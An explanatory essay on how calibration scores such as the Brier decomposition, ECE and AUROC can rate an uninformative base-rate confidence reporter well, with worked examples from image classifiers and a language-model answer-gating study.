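# Calibrated but Uninformative: What Calibration Scores Show About AI Confidence Reports

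## What calibration measures and how the Brier score divides

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance, and the same holds for every other probability she uses. Researchers now apply this standard to AI systems, because many of them attach probabilities to their outputs. An image classifier gives a probability that a photograph shows a dog, and a language model, when asked, gives a probability that its answer is right. That probability is the system's stated confidence, and people often treat a good calibration score as evidence that they can rely on it.

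Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 of them right, and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, since 70% of the answers labeled "70%" are right. But a user deciding whether to believe a particular answer learns only the system's overall accuracy from the label. The overall frequency of an event is its base rate (here, the system's average accuracy), and a system that always reports the base rate is a base-rate reporter.

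*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) reviews various ways to quantify calibration error and notes that always predicting the average is well calibrated under all of them. It calls this solution "trivial and unenlightening". The point is also familiar in meteorology. Bröcker (2008) observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the long-run frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it, but that most people would agree it is not a very informative one.

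So calibration is one of several virtues of a confidence report. The Brier score, an older and broader measure, includes calibration as one component, and separating the components shows what the base-rate reporter lacks.

### The Brier score and its three terms

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right (or the event happens) and 0 if not:

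$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.

To divide the score, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. Group $k$ holds a share $s_k$ of all answers, every answer in it has the confidence $p_k$, and a fraction $a_k$ of them are right. The right answers each cost $(1-p_k)^2$ and the wrong ones $p_k^2$, so the average cost within the group is

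$$a_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-a_k)p_k^2 = a_k - 2a_kp_k + p_k^2$$

Now add and subtract $a_k^2$, the step on which the line-by-line derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) turns. The right-hand side becomes $(p_k-a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$, and averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k s_k(p_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k s_ka_k(1-a_k)$$

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, a review of such decompositions, credits this split to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders, who published it in 1963. The first sum compares the forecaster's stated probabilities with what happened. The second is small when the answers in each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

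A further step separates what the forecaster contributes to that second sum from what the questions contribute. Write $b$ for the base rate, which is the weighted average of the $a_k$. The spread of the $a_k$ around their average equals their mean square minus $b^2$, and it follows that

$$\sum_k s_ka_k(1-a_k) = b(1-b) - \sum_k s_k(a_k-b)^2$$

Put this into the previous formula and the result is the three-term partition that Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, introduced and that most of the literature still uses:

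$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k s_k(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k s_k(a_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

**Calibration error** is the average squared gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. Meteorologists call it "reliability", which is confusing because lower values are better. It is zero when stated confidence matches observed frequency at every confidence level, so that, for example, claims made with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time.

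**Resolution** is the average squared distance between the groups' success rates and the base rate. It is high when the system's high-confidence answers succeed at a very different rate from its low-confidence ones. The formula does not include the stated probabilities $p_k$, which only sort answers into groups. Yates gives the example of a stock analyst who states even tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4) before every day on which the Dow Jones rises and odd tenths before every other day. His probabilities are nonsense at face value, but he has perfect resolution, and anyone who worked out the code could use his forecasts to make money.

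**Uncertainty** depends on the base rate alone. It peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all or none are. It is also the Brier score of a base-rate reporter, for whom calibration error and resolution are both zero. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, say that this term has nothing to do with forecast quality, which is true of rain. It is less true of a language model that grades its own answers, since there the base rate is the model's accuracy. A model that improves from 70% to 90% accuracy cuts its uncertainty term from 0.21 to 0.09 without getting any better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. (A model that collapsed to 10% accuracy would enjoy the same cut.)

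### Three reporters

Of the same 1,000 answers, 700 are right, so the uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every reporter. Reporter A, the base-rate reporter, always gives 0.7. Its calibration error and resolution are both zero, so its Brier score is 0.21.

Reporter B gives 0.9 on 600 answers, of which 540 are right, and 0.4 on the other 400, of which 160 are right. Both numbers match the observed frequencies, so B's calibration error is also zero. Its resolution is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.024 + 0.036 = 0.06, and its Brier score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

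Reporter C sorts the answers into the same two groups as B but overstates its confidence in both, giving 1.0 to the 600 and 0.6 to the 400. The resolution is still 0.06. The calibration error is now 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.006 + 0.016 = 0.022, and the Brier score is 0.022 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.172. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same score. The 60 wrong answers at 1.0 contribute 1 each, the 160 right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the 240 wrong answers at 0.6 contribute 0.36 each, for a total of 172 over 1,000 answers.

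C is worse calibrated than A but has the better Brier score. The score can fall because of better calibration, higher resolution or easier questions, so a lower score does not by itself show that a model is well calibrated. Even so, people often read the Brier score as a calibration score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), for example, lists it among the best-known calibration metrics and says that lower scores mean the model is well calibrated. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, includes this interpretation in a list of five common errors in clinical research.

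A forecaster can get a better Brier score by answering easier questions, and this is probably the route that misleads most in practice. Hoessly simulated a forecaster who knows every patient's true risk, with risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and found a median Brier score of 0.167. In another simulated population, where outcomes were easier to predict, a model that overstated each risk by ten percentage points scored 0.064. The flawed model scored better only because of the patients it was tested on. Yates compares two diagnosticians, one who scored 0.13 on cases where 10% had the disease and one who scored 0.23 on cases where 45% did. Once the uncertainty terms are subtracted, the first did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate, and the second did slightly better. Comparisons of Brier scores between AI models have the same problem when the models answered different questions,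 or answered the same questions with different accuracy.

Hoessly also warns against the reverse mistake. If every patient's true risk is close to the average, even perfect predictions score near $b(1-b)$. Low resolution can therefore mean that the patients' risks differed little.

### Expected calibration error, AUROC and the skill score

Papers on language models tend to report other measures beside the Brier score, or instead of it. The most common is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, usually by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of answers:

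$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k s_k\,|p_k - a_k|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the calibration term of the Brier score with absolute values in place of squares. It has no resolution term. A and B both have an ECE of 0, and C has an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026), a paper on confidence estimates for language models, compares several ways to attach confidence to the answers of a hypothetical model that is right half the time. An oracle gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, while a base-rate method gives 0.5 to every answer. Both have an ECE of 0, although the base-rate method doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A third method gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It is as useful as the oracle to someone who trusts any answer rated above 0.5, yet its ECE is 0.25, far worse than the base-rate method's.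 *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a related problem on easy benchmarks, where accuracy is high and a uniformly confident system can get a deceptively low ECE.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. For A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For B there are 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 540 × 240 = 129,600 of them, and 70,800 are ties, so the AUROC is (129,600 + 35,400) / 210,000, or about 0.79. C has the same AUROC, because AUROC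 depends only on the order of the confidences and C ranks the answers exactly as B does. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on how language models state confidence before and after reasoning, distinguishes "absolute calibration", which is agreement between confidence and accuracy, from "failure prediction", which is telling right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecaster. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) gives it as $1 - \text{Brier}/\text{Brier}_{\text{ref}}$, so the reference scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 1. With the base-rate reporter as the reference, this equals $(\text{resolution} - \text{calibration error})/\text{uncertainty}$. A scores 0, B scores 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29, and C scores 0.038/0.21, or about 0.18.

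| Reporter | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 on 600, 0.4 on 400 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| C | 1.0 on 600, 0.6 on 400 | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.172 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

ECE ranks A and B equally, ahead of C, while AUROC ranks B and C equally, ahead of A. Only the Brier score and the skill score built on it separate all three. They rank B first, then C, then A, because under these scores C's extra information outweighs its exaggeration. Whether a user would agree with that order depends on the harm that errors cause them.

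### Scores that favour honest reports

Unlike ECE, the Brier score is strictly proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Suppose she believes that an event has probability $q$ and states $p$. By the algebra above, her expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. She controls only the first term, which is zero only when $p = q$. This argument assumes that she cannot influence the outcome. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that when the skill score uses the base rate of the same sample as its reference, it is proper only in the limit of large samples, because the reference shifts with the outcomes.

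A forecaster can get a worse ECE by reporting honestly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities of $T$ events, all between 1/3 and 2/3. If she reports them, practically every report is a different number, so each group contains a single event. The observed frequency in each group is then 0 or 1, which differs from her report by at least 1/3. If she says 0.5 every time, she has only sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Binning reduces the advantage of saying 0.5 but doesn't remove it. The paper also proves that, for the known calibration measures, replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

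Hartline and colleagues then construct a truthful measure, meaning that stating the true probabilities minimises its expected value. This is an improvement, but calibration still doesn't test whether forecasts are useful. They reasonably require that a calibration measure go to zero on large samples for any calibrated forecaster, including one who always reports the base rate.

### What recalibration can repair

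Reporter C's fault is easy to fix. Someone who has watched C for long enough knows that the observed frequency is 0.9 when C reports 1.0 and 0.4 when C reports 0.6, and can substitute those numbers. This is called recalibration, and it makes C's reports the same as B's. Recalibration doesn't help A, because A's single label, 0.7, already matches the observed frequency.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) uses recalibration to define the terms, and these definitions are easier to remember than the sums. Calibration error is how much recalibration lowers the Brier score. For C, this is 0.172 − 0.15 = 0.022. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecast's Brier score is than the base rate's, which is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06.

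Even a cleverer correction of this kind cannot give A any resolution, because its only input is the stated confidence. It must return the same number for any two answers with the same confidence. It can relabel or merge groups, but splitting one would take information about the individual answers that the report does not contain. Bröcker proves more generally that, under every strictly proper score, a forecast that is a function of another cannot have the higher resolution. Overwriting both of B's numbers with 0.7 turns B into A, a kind of coarsening that statisticians call a garbling, but no correction of A's numbers can recover B's.

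For an AI developer, a large calibration error is therefore less worrying than poor resolution, at least when past outcomes are available and future questions resemble past ones. Zhu and Ebert say that statistical correction can in principle always fix the calibration of weather forecasts, but not their resolution. They also call the two attributes independent. Changing the labels while keeping the groups, as in the step from C to B, does change only the calibration error, but changing the forecasting method usually changes the groups too, and then both terms change.

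### Limits of the arithmetic

The derivation assumed that all answers in a group share the same confidence. Many systems give finely graded numbers, so analysts put 0.81 and 0.88 in the same bin, and the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that the remainder is the variance of the forecasts within bins minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In the paper's example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperature, the usual three terms overshot the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there were few bins. Calibration error and resolution both tended to grow with the number of bins, so neither figure means much without that number.

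Doing without bins can be worse. If every confidence is distinct, each group has one member, so the calibration term equals the entire Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) rightly calls this case trivial. Its alternative is to fit a rising curve from confidence to accuracy (isotonic regression), which avoids this problem.

Small samples also bias the estimates. Suppose a reporter who knows nothing assigns ten labels, all very close to 0.7, at random to 100 answers, with ten answers per label. By chance, some groups will contain nine right answers and others five. The measured resolution will average about 0.019, nearly a third of B's, but all of it is noise. The measured calibration error will average about 0.021 for the same reason. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) reports that the sample decomposition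 therefore overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Corrections exist, but according to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), they never remove the bias entirely.

### Why the climate became the yardstick

The three terms came out of a practical dispute at weather services over how to grade forecasters. Brier complained that existing grading schemes tempted forecasters to predict whatever would score well instead of what they expected to happen. He proposed the quadratic score as a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. By the time *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* appeared in 1988, the US National Weather Service was using a version slightly modified by Sanders.

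A score needs a baseline, and Brier's paper already contains the one that meteorology adopted. In his worked example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. He noted that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best to say 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecaster in his example scored 0.19 on the same scale. (Halved, 0.42 is 0.21 again, since 0.3 and 0.7 give the same uncertainty term.) In practice nobody knows how often it will rain in the coming weeks, so a forecaster without skill uses the long-run frequency from climate records. This forecast, called "climatology", became the reference because it is easy to produce, always available, and the best that a constant forecast can do.

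Yates doubts that "no skill" is a fair name for always forecasting the base rate, because knowing the base rate takes knowledge. A banker would probably estimate the default rate on personal loans much better than a layperson would. Siegert objects instead that climatology, which forecasts the long-run average, is often too easy to beat. He examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, which have been rising, using an analogue of the Brier score for continuous quantities. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 kelvin relative to climatology, but only 0.043 kelvin relative to a simple rule based on the previous year's temperature. Similarly, a language model that is reliable in arithmetic and poor at law would beat the overall base rate by reporting its average accuracy for each subject, but those reports wouldn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones within a subject.

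### Three separate questions

Brier also wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because their usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Three decades later, Yates found that research still emphasised calibration, perhaps to the neglect of more important qualities. The same could be said of much current work on AI confidence.

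Calibration error and ECE measure whether a confidence report is calibrated, within the limits of binning and sample size. A and B pass this test, and C fails.

Is it informative? Resolution and AUROC answer this. B and C pass, and A fails, however good its calibration score.

None of these measures can show whether a system's stated confidence matches what it believes, because they use only the stated confidence and the outcome. Reporter A may have no idea which of its answers are wrong, or it may hold B's probabilities internally and say 0.7 regardless. Every figure in its row of the table would be the same in either case. C may be overstating its internal confidence, or it may be sincere but mistaken. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster who cares about the score a reason to report its internal confidence accurately, but it doesn't measure whether the forecaster does so. Checking that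 requires a separate estimate of the system's internal confidence, drawn from the model itself rather than from its statement. Whether such an estimate counts as a belief is disputed.

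## An image classifier that always reports its average accuracy

Turning a real system into a base-rate reporter is easy. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) did this to a working image classifier in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* and compared the result with standard recalibration methods. The modified classifier had by far the lowest calibration error.

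The demonstration dates from 2024 and was revised in 2025. It uses an older classifier, a vision transformer (a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches) from around 2021, which was then the most downloaded model of its type in a public library. Newer classifiers would give different figures, but the trick would work just as well on them because it discards the model's own confidences.

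### Replacing every confidence with one number

Chidambaram and Ge used 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the classifier gives every class a probability. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its stated confidence. They set aside 10,000 images and measured the classifier's accuracy on them. They then kept its answers on the other 40,000 but replaced every confidence with that accuracy, about 0.85. They call this mean replacement recalibration. Some scores need a probability for every class, so they divided the remaining 0.15 equally among the other 999 classes.

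The main competitor was temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced after finding that the large networks of the time were far more confident than accurate. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before the conversion:

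$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With three classes and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67 at $T=1$. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.51, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes never changes, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, averaged over all cases. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper.)

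They also tried isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces the confidences in each bin with the observed frequency. The table gives the results on the 40,000 test images, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Multi-class Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
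| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Judged on accuracy and ECE, mean replacement is the best method here. It leaves the accuracy untouched and has an ECE about one-fourteenth of temperature scaling's. But its log loss is more than double that of the unmodified classifier, and its Brier score is the worst in the table. (The two infinite log losses arise because those methods sometimes give the correct class a probability of zero.)

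Temperature scaling improved every score that it changed. It did so by raising the confidences of the classifier, a transformer, so the classifier was mostly underconfident, unlike the networks that Guo and colleagues studied.

Chidambaram and Ge repeated the comparison with three other ImageNet classifiers and with a smaller network on two other image collections. In all five cases, mean replacement had the lowest ECE, between 0.07 and 0.34, but a worse log loss and Brier score than the unmodified model.

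### The arithmetic behind the scores

All the figures in the last row follow from the accuracy. Every answer has the same confidence, so they all fall into one bin, and ECE is the gap between accuracy on the 10,000 held-out images and on the 40,000 test images. That gap was 0.18 percentage points. Samples of this size would often differ by that much by chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points.

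For the other two scores, take the constant to be 0.8514. Each of the 999 remaining classes then gets 0.1486/999, or about 0.000149. When the answer is right, the log loss is −ln 0.8514 = 0.1609. When it is wrong, the correct class is one of the 999, and the loss is −ln 0.000149, or about 8.813. The average is

$$0.8514 \times 0.1609 + 0.1486 \times 8.813 = 1.447$$

which, without the rounding, is the 144.66 in the table.

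The multi-class Brier score adds up the squared errors over all 1,000 classes. A right answer costs 0.1486² = 0.0221, plus a negligible amount for the other classes. A wrong answer costs 0.8514² = 0.7249 for the class that the classifier chose and almost exactly 1 (0.9997) for the correct class, which had nearly no probability. The average is

$$0.8514 \times 0.0221 + 0.1486 \times 1.7246 = 0.2751$$

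The jump in log loss exaggerates the harm done by the constant confidence alone. Of the log loss of 1.447, only 0.420 comes from the constant, and about 1.026 (0.1486 × ln 999) comes from treating all 999 alternatives as equally likely. A classifier that mistakes one breed of terrier for another will often have given the correct breed a fair amount of probability, and mean replacement discards that information. Similarly, 0.1265 of the Brier score is the uncertainty term 0.8514 × 0.1486, which any classifier that always reports its base rate incurs, and nearly all the rest is the penalty for giving the correct class almost no probability. Chidambaram and Ge mention that the trick could be combined with a cleverer choice of the other probabilities, which would make it harder to spot.

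### Which measures detect it

Accuracy depends only on the answers, which mean replacement keeps, and ECE has no resolution term, so reporting both does not help.

Better calibration measures don't help either. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) pointed out that ECE lets overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel inside a bin. They proposed, among other remedies, bins that each hold the same number of predictions. Chidambaram and Ge computed a measure with such bins and another that replaces bins with a smooth curve, and mean replacement scored 0.18 on both.

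Log loss, the multi-class Brier score or AUROC applied to the confidences would each have exposed the trick. AUROC is 0.5 for any classifier that always reports its base rate. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge this but prefer scores that cover all the classes. They warn in particular against computing the Brier score from the top confidence alone, and give an extreme example in which a classifier with 1,000 classes always chooses a wrong one, with a confidence just above 0.001. Its squared error on whether its answer is right is about 0.000001, which is nearly perfect, but its multi-class Brier score is close to 1.

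The warning is fair for anyone comparing classifiers. But a user who only wants to know whether to believe an answer can correctly conclude from this classifier's confidence that she shouldn't. The score is low because the uncertainty term is zero for a model that is never right, and anyone who checked its accuracy would immediately see that it always fails.

### Grouping loss

A calibrated classifier can give the same confidence to cases with very different probabilities, and a constant confidence is the extreme case. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, while only 20% of another do, so 0.6 is badly wrong for every person even though it matches the rate for the whole group.

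The two subgroups must be the same size for these numbers to average 60%. Saying 0.6 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.24 (in the single-outcome form), whereas saying 1.0 for one half and 0.2 for the other would give 0.08. The difference of 0.16 is the grouping loss, which for the Brier score is the variance of the true chances among cases with the same confidence. The remaining 0.08 is irreducible, provided that nothing in the data could separate the people further.

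In the decomposition, grouping loss and irreducible loss add up to uncertainty minus resolution. Separating them helps show why resolution is low. As Hoessly warned, low resolution may only mean that the cases differ little, and then the grouping loss is low too. If the cases differ a lot and the confidences don't reflect it, the grouping loss is high. It is highest for a base-rate reporter, who puts every case in one group.

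Nobody knows the true chances, because each image has one label and the classifier is either right or wrong about it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate a lower bound. They take the cases in one confidence bin and use a decision tree to divide them into regions based on the network's internal representation of the images. They fit the tree on one part of the data and compare the regions' accuracies on another part, correcting for binning and sampling error. If the accuracies still differ, the bin mixes easy cases with hard ones.

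They applied this to 15 vision models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and found little or no grouping loss on photographs of that kind. On a variant made up of images such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the models had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. After isotonic recalibration, one model was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics that were new to it but showed no sign of any on topics from its training. The method gives only a lower bound, so a model may have grouping loss that it does not detect.

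Chidambaram and Ge don't separate the grouping loss from the irreducible loss, which makes estimation easier. The irreducible loss is the same for every model tested on the same data, so it can't affect how the models rank. The combined loss is therefore enough to choose between models, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might have the best possible probabilities or poor ones, depending on how much of the 0.15 is irreducible.

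### What papers report

Several influential papers reported little besides accuracy and ECE, according to Chidambaram and Ge. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported only those two and a related measure of overconfidence in their 2019 paper, which prompted research on how a training method called mixup affects calibration. Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Wen and colleagues (2021), who studied combining several networks, reported accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE. Two early studies of language models, by Jiang and colleagues and by Desai and Durrett, reported accuracy and ECE. Guo and colleagues used ECE as their primary measure of calibration and put the log losses of the recalibrated models in an appendix.

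Chidambaram and Ge say they are "not at all calling into question the advances" in these papers, and that later work has repeatedly confirmed many of the findings. This seems right, since a method may have done more than flatten the confidences even if two numbers couldn't show readers that it had. Temperature scaling, for example, also passes the stricter test in the table above.

Flattening can also happen by accident. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) estimate which lines of AI-written code will need repair. They found that Platt scaling, the two-parameter method from which temperature scaling derives, sometimes gives every prediction the same probability, which they call "bucket collapse". They report the Brier skill score and AUROC alongside ECE. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training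 a language model's confidence. Both had similarly low ECE in most cases, but one had a worse AUROC when training labels were scarce, and the paper suggests that its confidences had stayed close to the average accuracy.

Some 2026 work has moved away from ECE. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by how much they improve proper scores. Mean replacement made the vision transformer's proper scores worse. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical data, judges predicted probabilities mainly by log loss and the Brier score, with ECE as a supplement. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a method can have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, and reports both measures. *JUCAL* (2026) calls a trick much like mean replacement "absurd"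 but still includes ECE results, with a warning.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* acknowledges the weakness of ECE but still reports it, because the metric is easy to interpret and earlier work used it. These examples can't show how common either practice is. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) plans an audit of what articles from 2022 to 2025 reported, but does not carry it out.

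The Brier score isn't reliable for every comparison either. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that it improves mechanically with accuracy, even when the confidences behave identically. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between temperature scaling and mean replacement, because neither changed the transformer's answers.

Developers of large language models often publish no calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score. To explain why, they compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which reports lower confidence when it is wrong. They attribute this difference to calibration,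 but it is a difference in resolution, since the other model could say 90% every time and be perfectly calibrated. They know that predicting the overall accuracy can push ECE toward zero, but their proposal does not specify which calibration score to publish. If that score were ECE, benchmark results would consist of accuracy and ECE, the two measures on which mean replacement did best.

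## A language model's confidence used to decide which answers to check

A company that uses a language model to answer routine questions may want people to check only the doubtful answers. The system can act on answers with a confidence score above a threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared eight scores for this purpose in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, tied for the lowest of the eight, yet no threshold on it could select a set of answers that were 90% right.

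The model was the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It answered 10,705 questions. Of these, 10,541 came from SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 164 came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. A program compared the model's answers with reference answers and marked 81% as correct.

Coverage is the share of all answers that the system can accept without review while meeting the company's accuracy requirement. If the company requires 90% of the unchecked answers to be right, a base-rate reporter has zero coverage. It gives every answer the same score, so the system must accept all of them or none, and accepting all would give only 81% accuracy. With a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the system could accept all the right answers, plus wrong ones until these made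 up 10% of the accepted answers. Coverage would then be 0.81/0.90, or 90%. If the company required 95% accuracy, the maximum coverage would be about 85%.

### The main scores

To get the **stated confidence**, Alves and Vermeersch added an output field where the model gives the probability that its answer is right. The extra field changed some answers, and accuracy in this run was 80%. The **judging call** is a new call in which the same model receives the question and its own answer, writes a short reason, and then gives a probability.

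The **token log-probability** requires no further question to the model. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $N$ tokens in the answer:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\text{token}_i)\right)$$

A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The score had an AUROC of 0.80 when computed over the answer alone, but 0.64 when computed over the entire output, which includes formatting and a sentence of explanation.

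The **hidden-state classifier** reads the model's internal computation. At each token, the last layer of this model produces 2,304 numbers, its hidden state. The classifier takes the hidden state at the final token of the answer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Alves and Vermeersch trained these weights on about 75,000 graded answers to other questions from the same two collections and left the language model itself unchanged. (Whether a signal of this kind is a belief is a separate matter.)

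The table also includes a typed-decision model, a separate model that reads the question and answer and returns a probability without writing any text.

| Score | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Judging call | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
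| Typed-decision model | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% |
| Token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

The hidden-state classifier has the worst ECE in the table but by far the best coverage. At the 95% requirement, it accepts 62.1% of the answers, and the wrong answers it accepts make up about 3% of all answers. Of the answers left for reviewers, 43% are wrong, compared with 19% overall.

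The Brier score doesn't show which confidence measure works best for this gate either. The classifier's Brier score is roughly 0.07 (calibration error) − 0.064 (resolution) + 0.16 (uncertainty), which is no better than a base-rate reporter's. The token log-probability and the typed-decision model both score better, at 0.13. But the gate uses only the order of the confidence scores, which the classifier's calibration error doesn't affect.

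### Why the stated confidence accepts nothing

Across all 10,705 questions, the model stated only eight different confidence values, and one of them accounted for nearly all the answers.

The small resolution comes mostly from the few answers that score below a threshold of 0.5. Practically all the right answers score above 0.5, but so do 91% of the wrong ones. Since 20% of the answers in this run were wrong, only about 1.8% of all answers are both wrong and below the threshold. If no right answers fall there, this group has a success rate of zero, against a base rate of 0.8, and contributes 0.018 × 0.8² = 0.0115 of the reported 0.012. A low stated confidence is therefore a good warning, but it rarely appears. About 82% of the other answers are right, but these answers share a few high confidence values, and no threshold can separate answers that have the same value.

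The clustering also explains the small calibration error. If the stated confidence for most answers is about seven percentage points from their actual accuracy, the squared gap is 0.07², or about 0.005, close to the reported 0.006. The model was only slightly overconfident at most of the values it used, because its accuracy happened to be high. Its confidence reports were close to what mean replacement would have produced, though no one had computed the mean.

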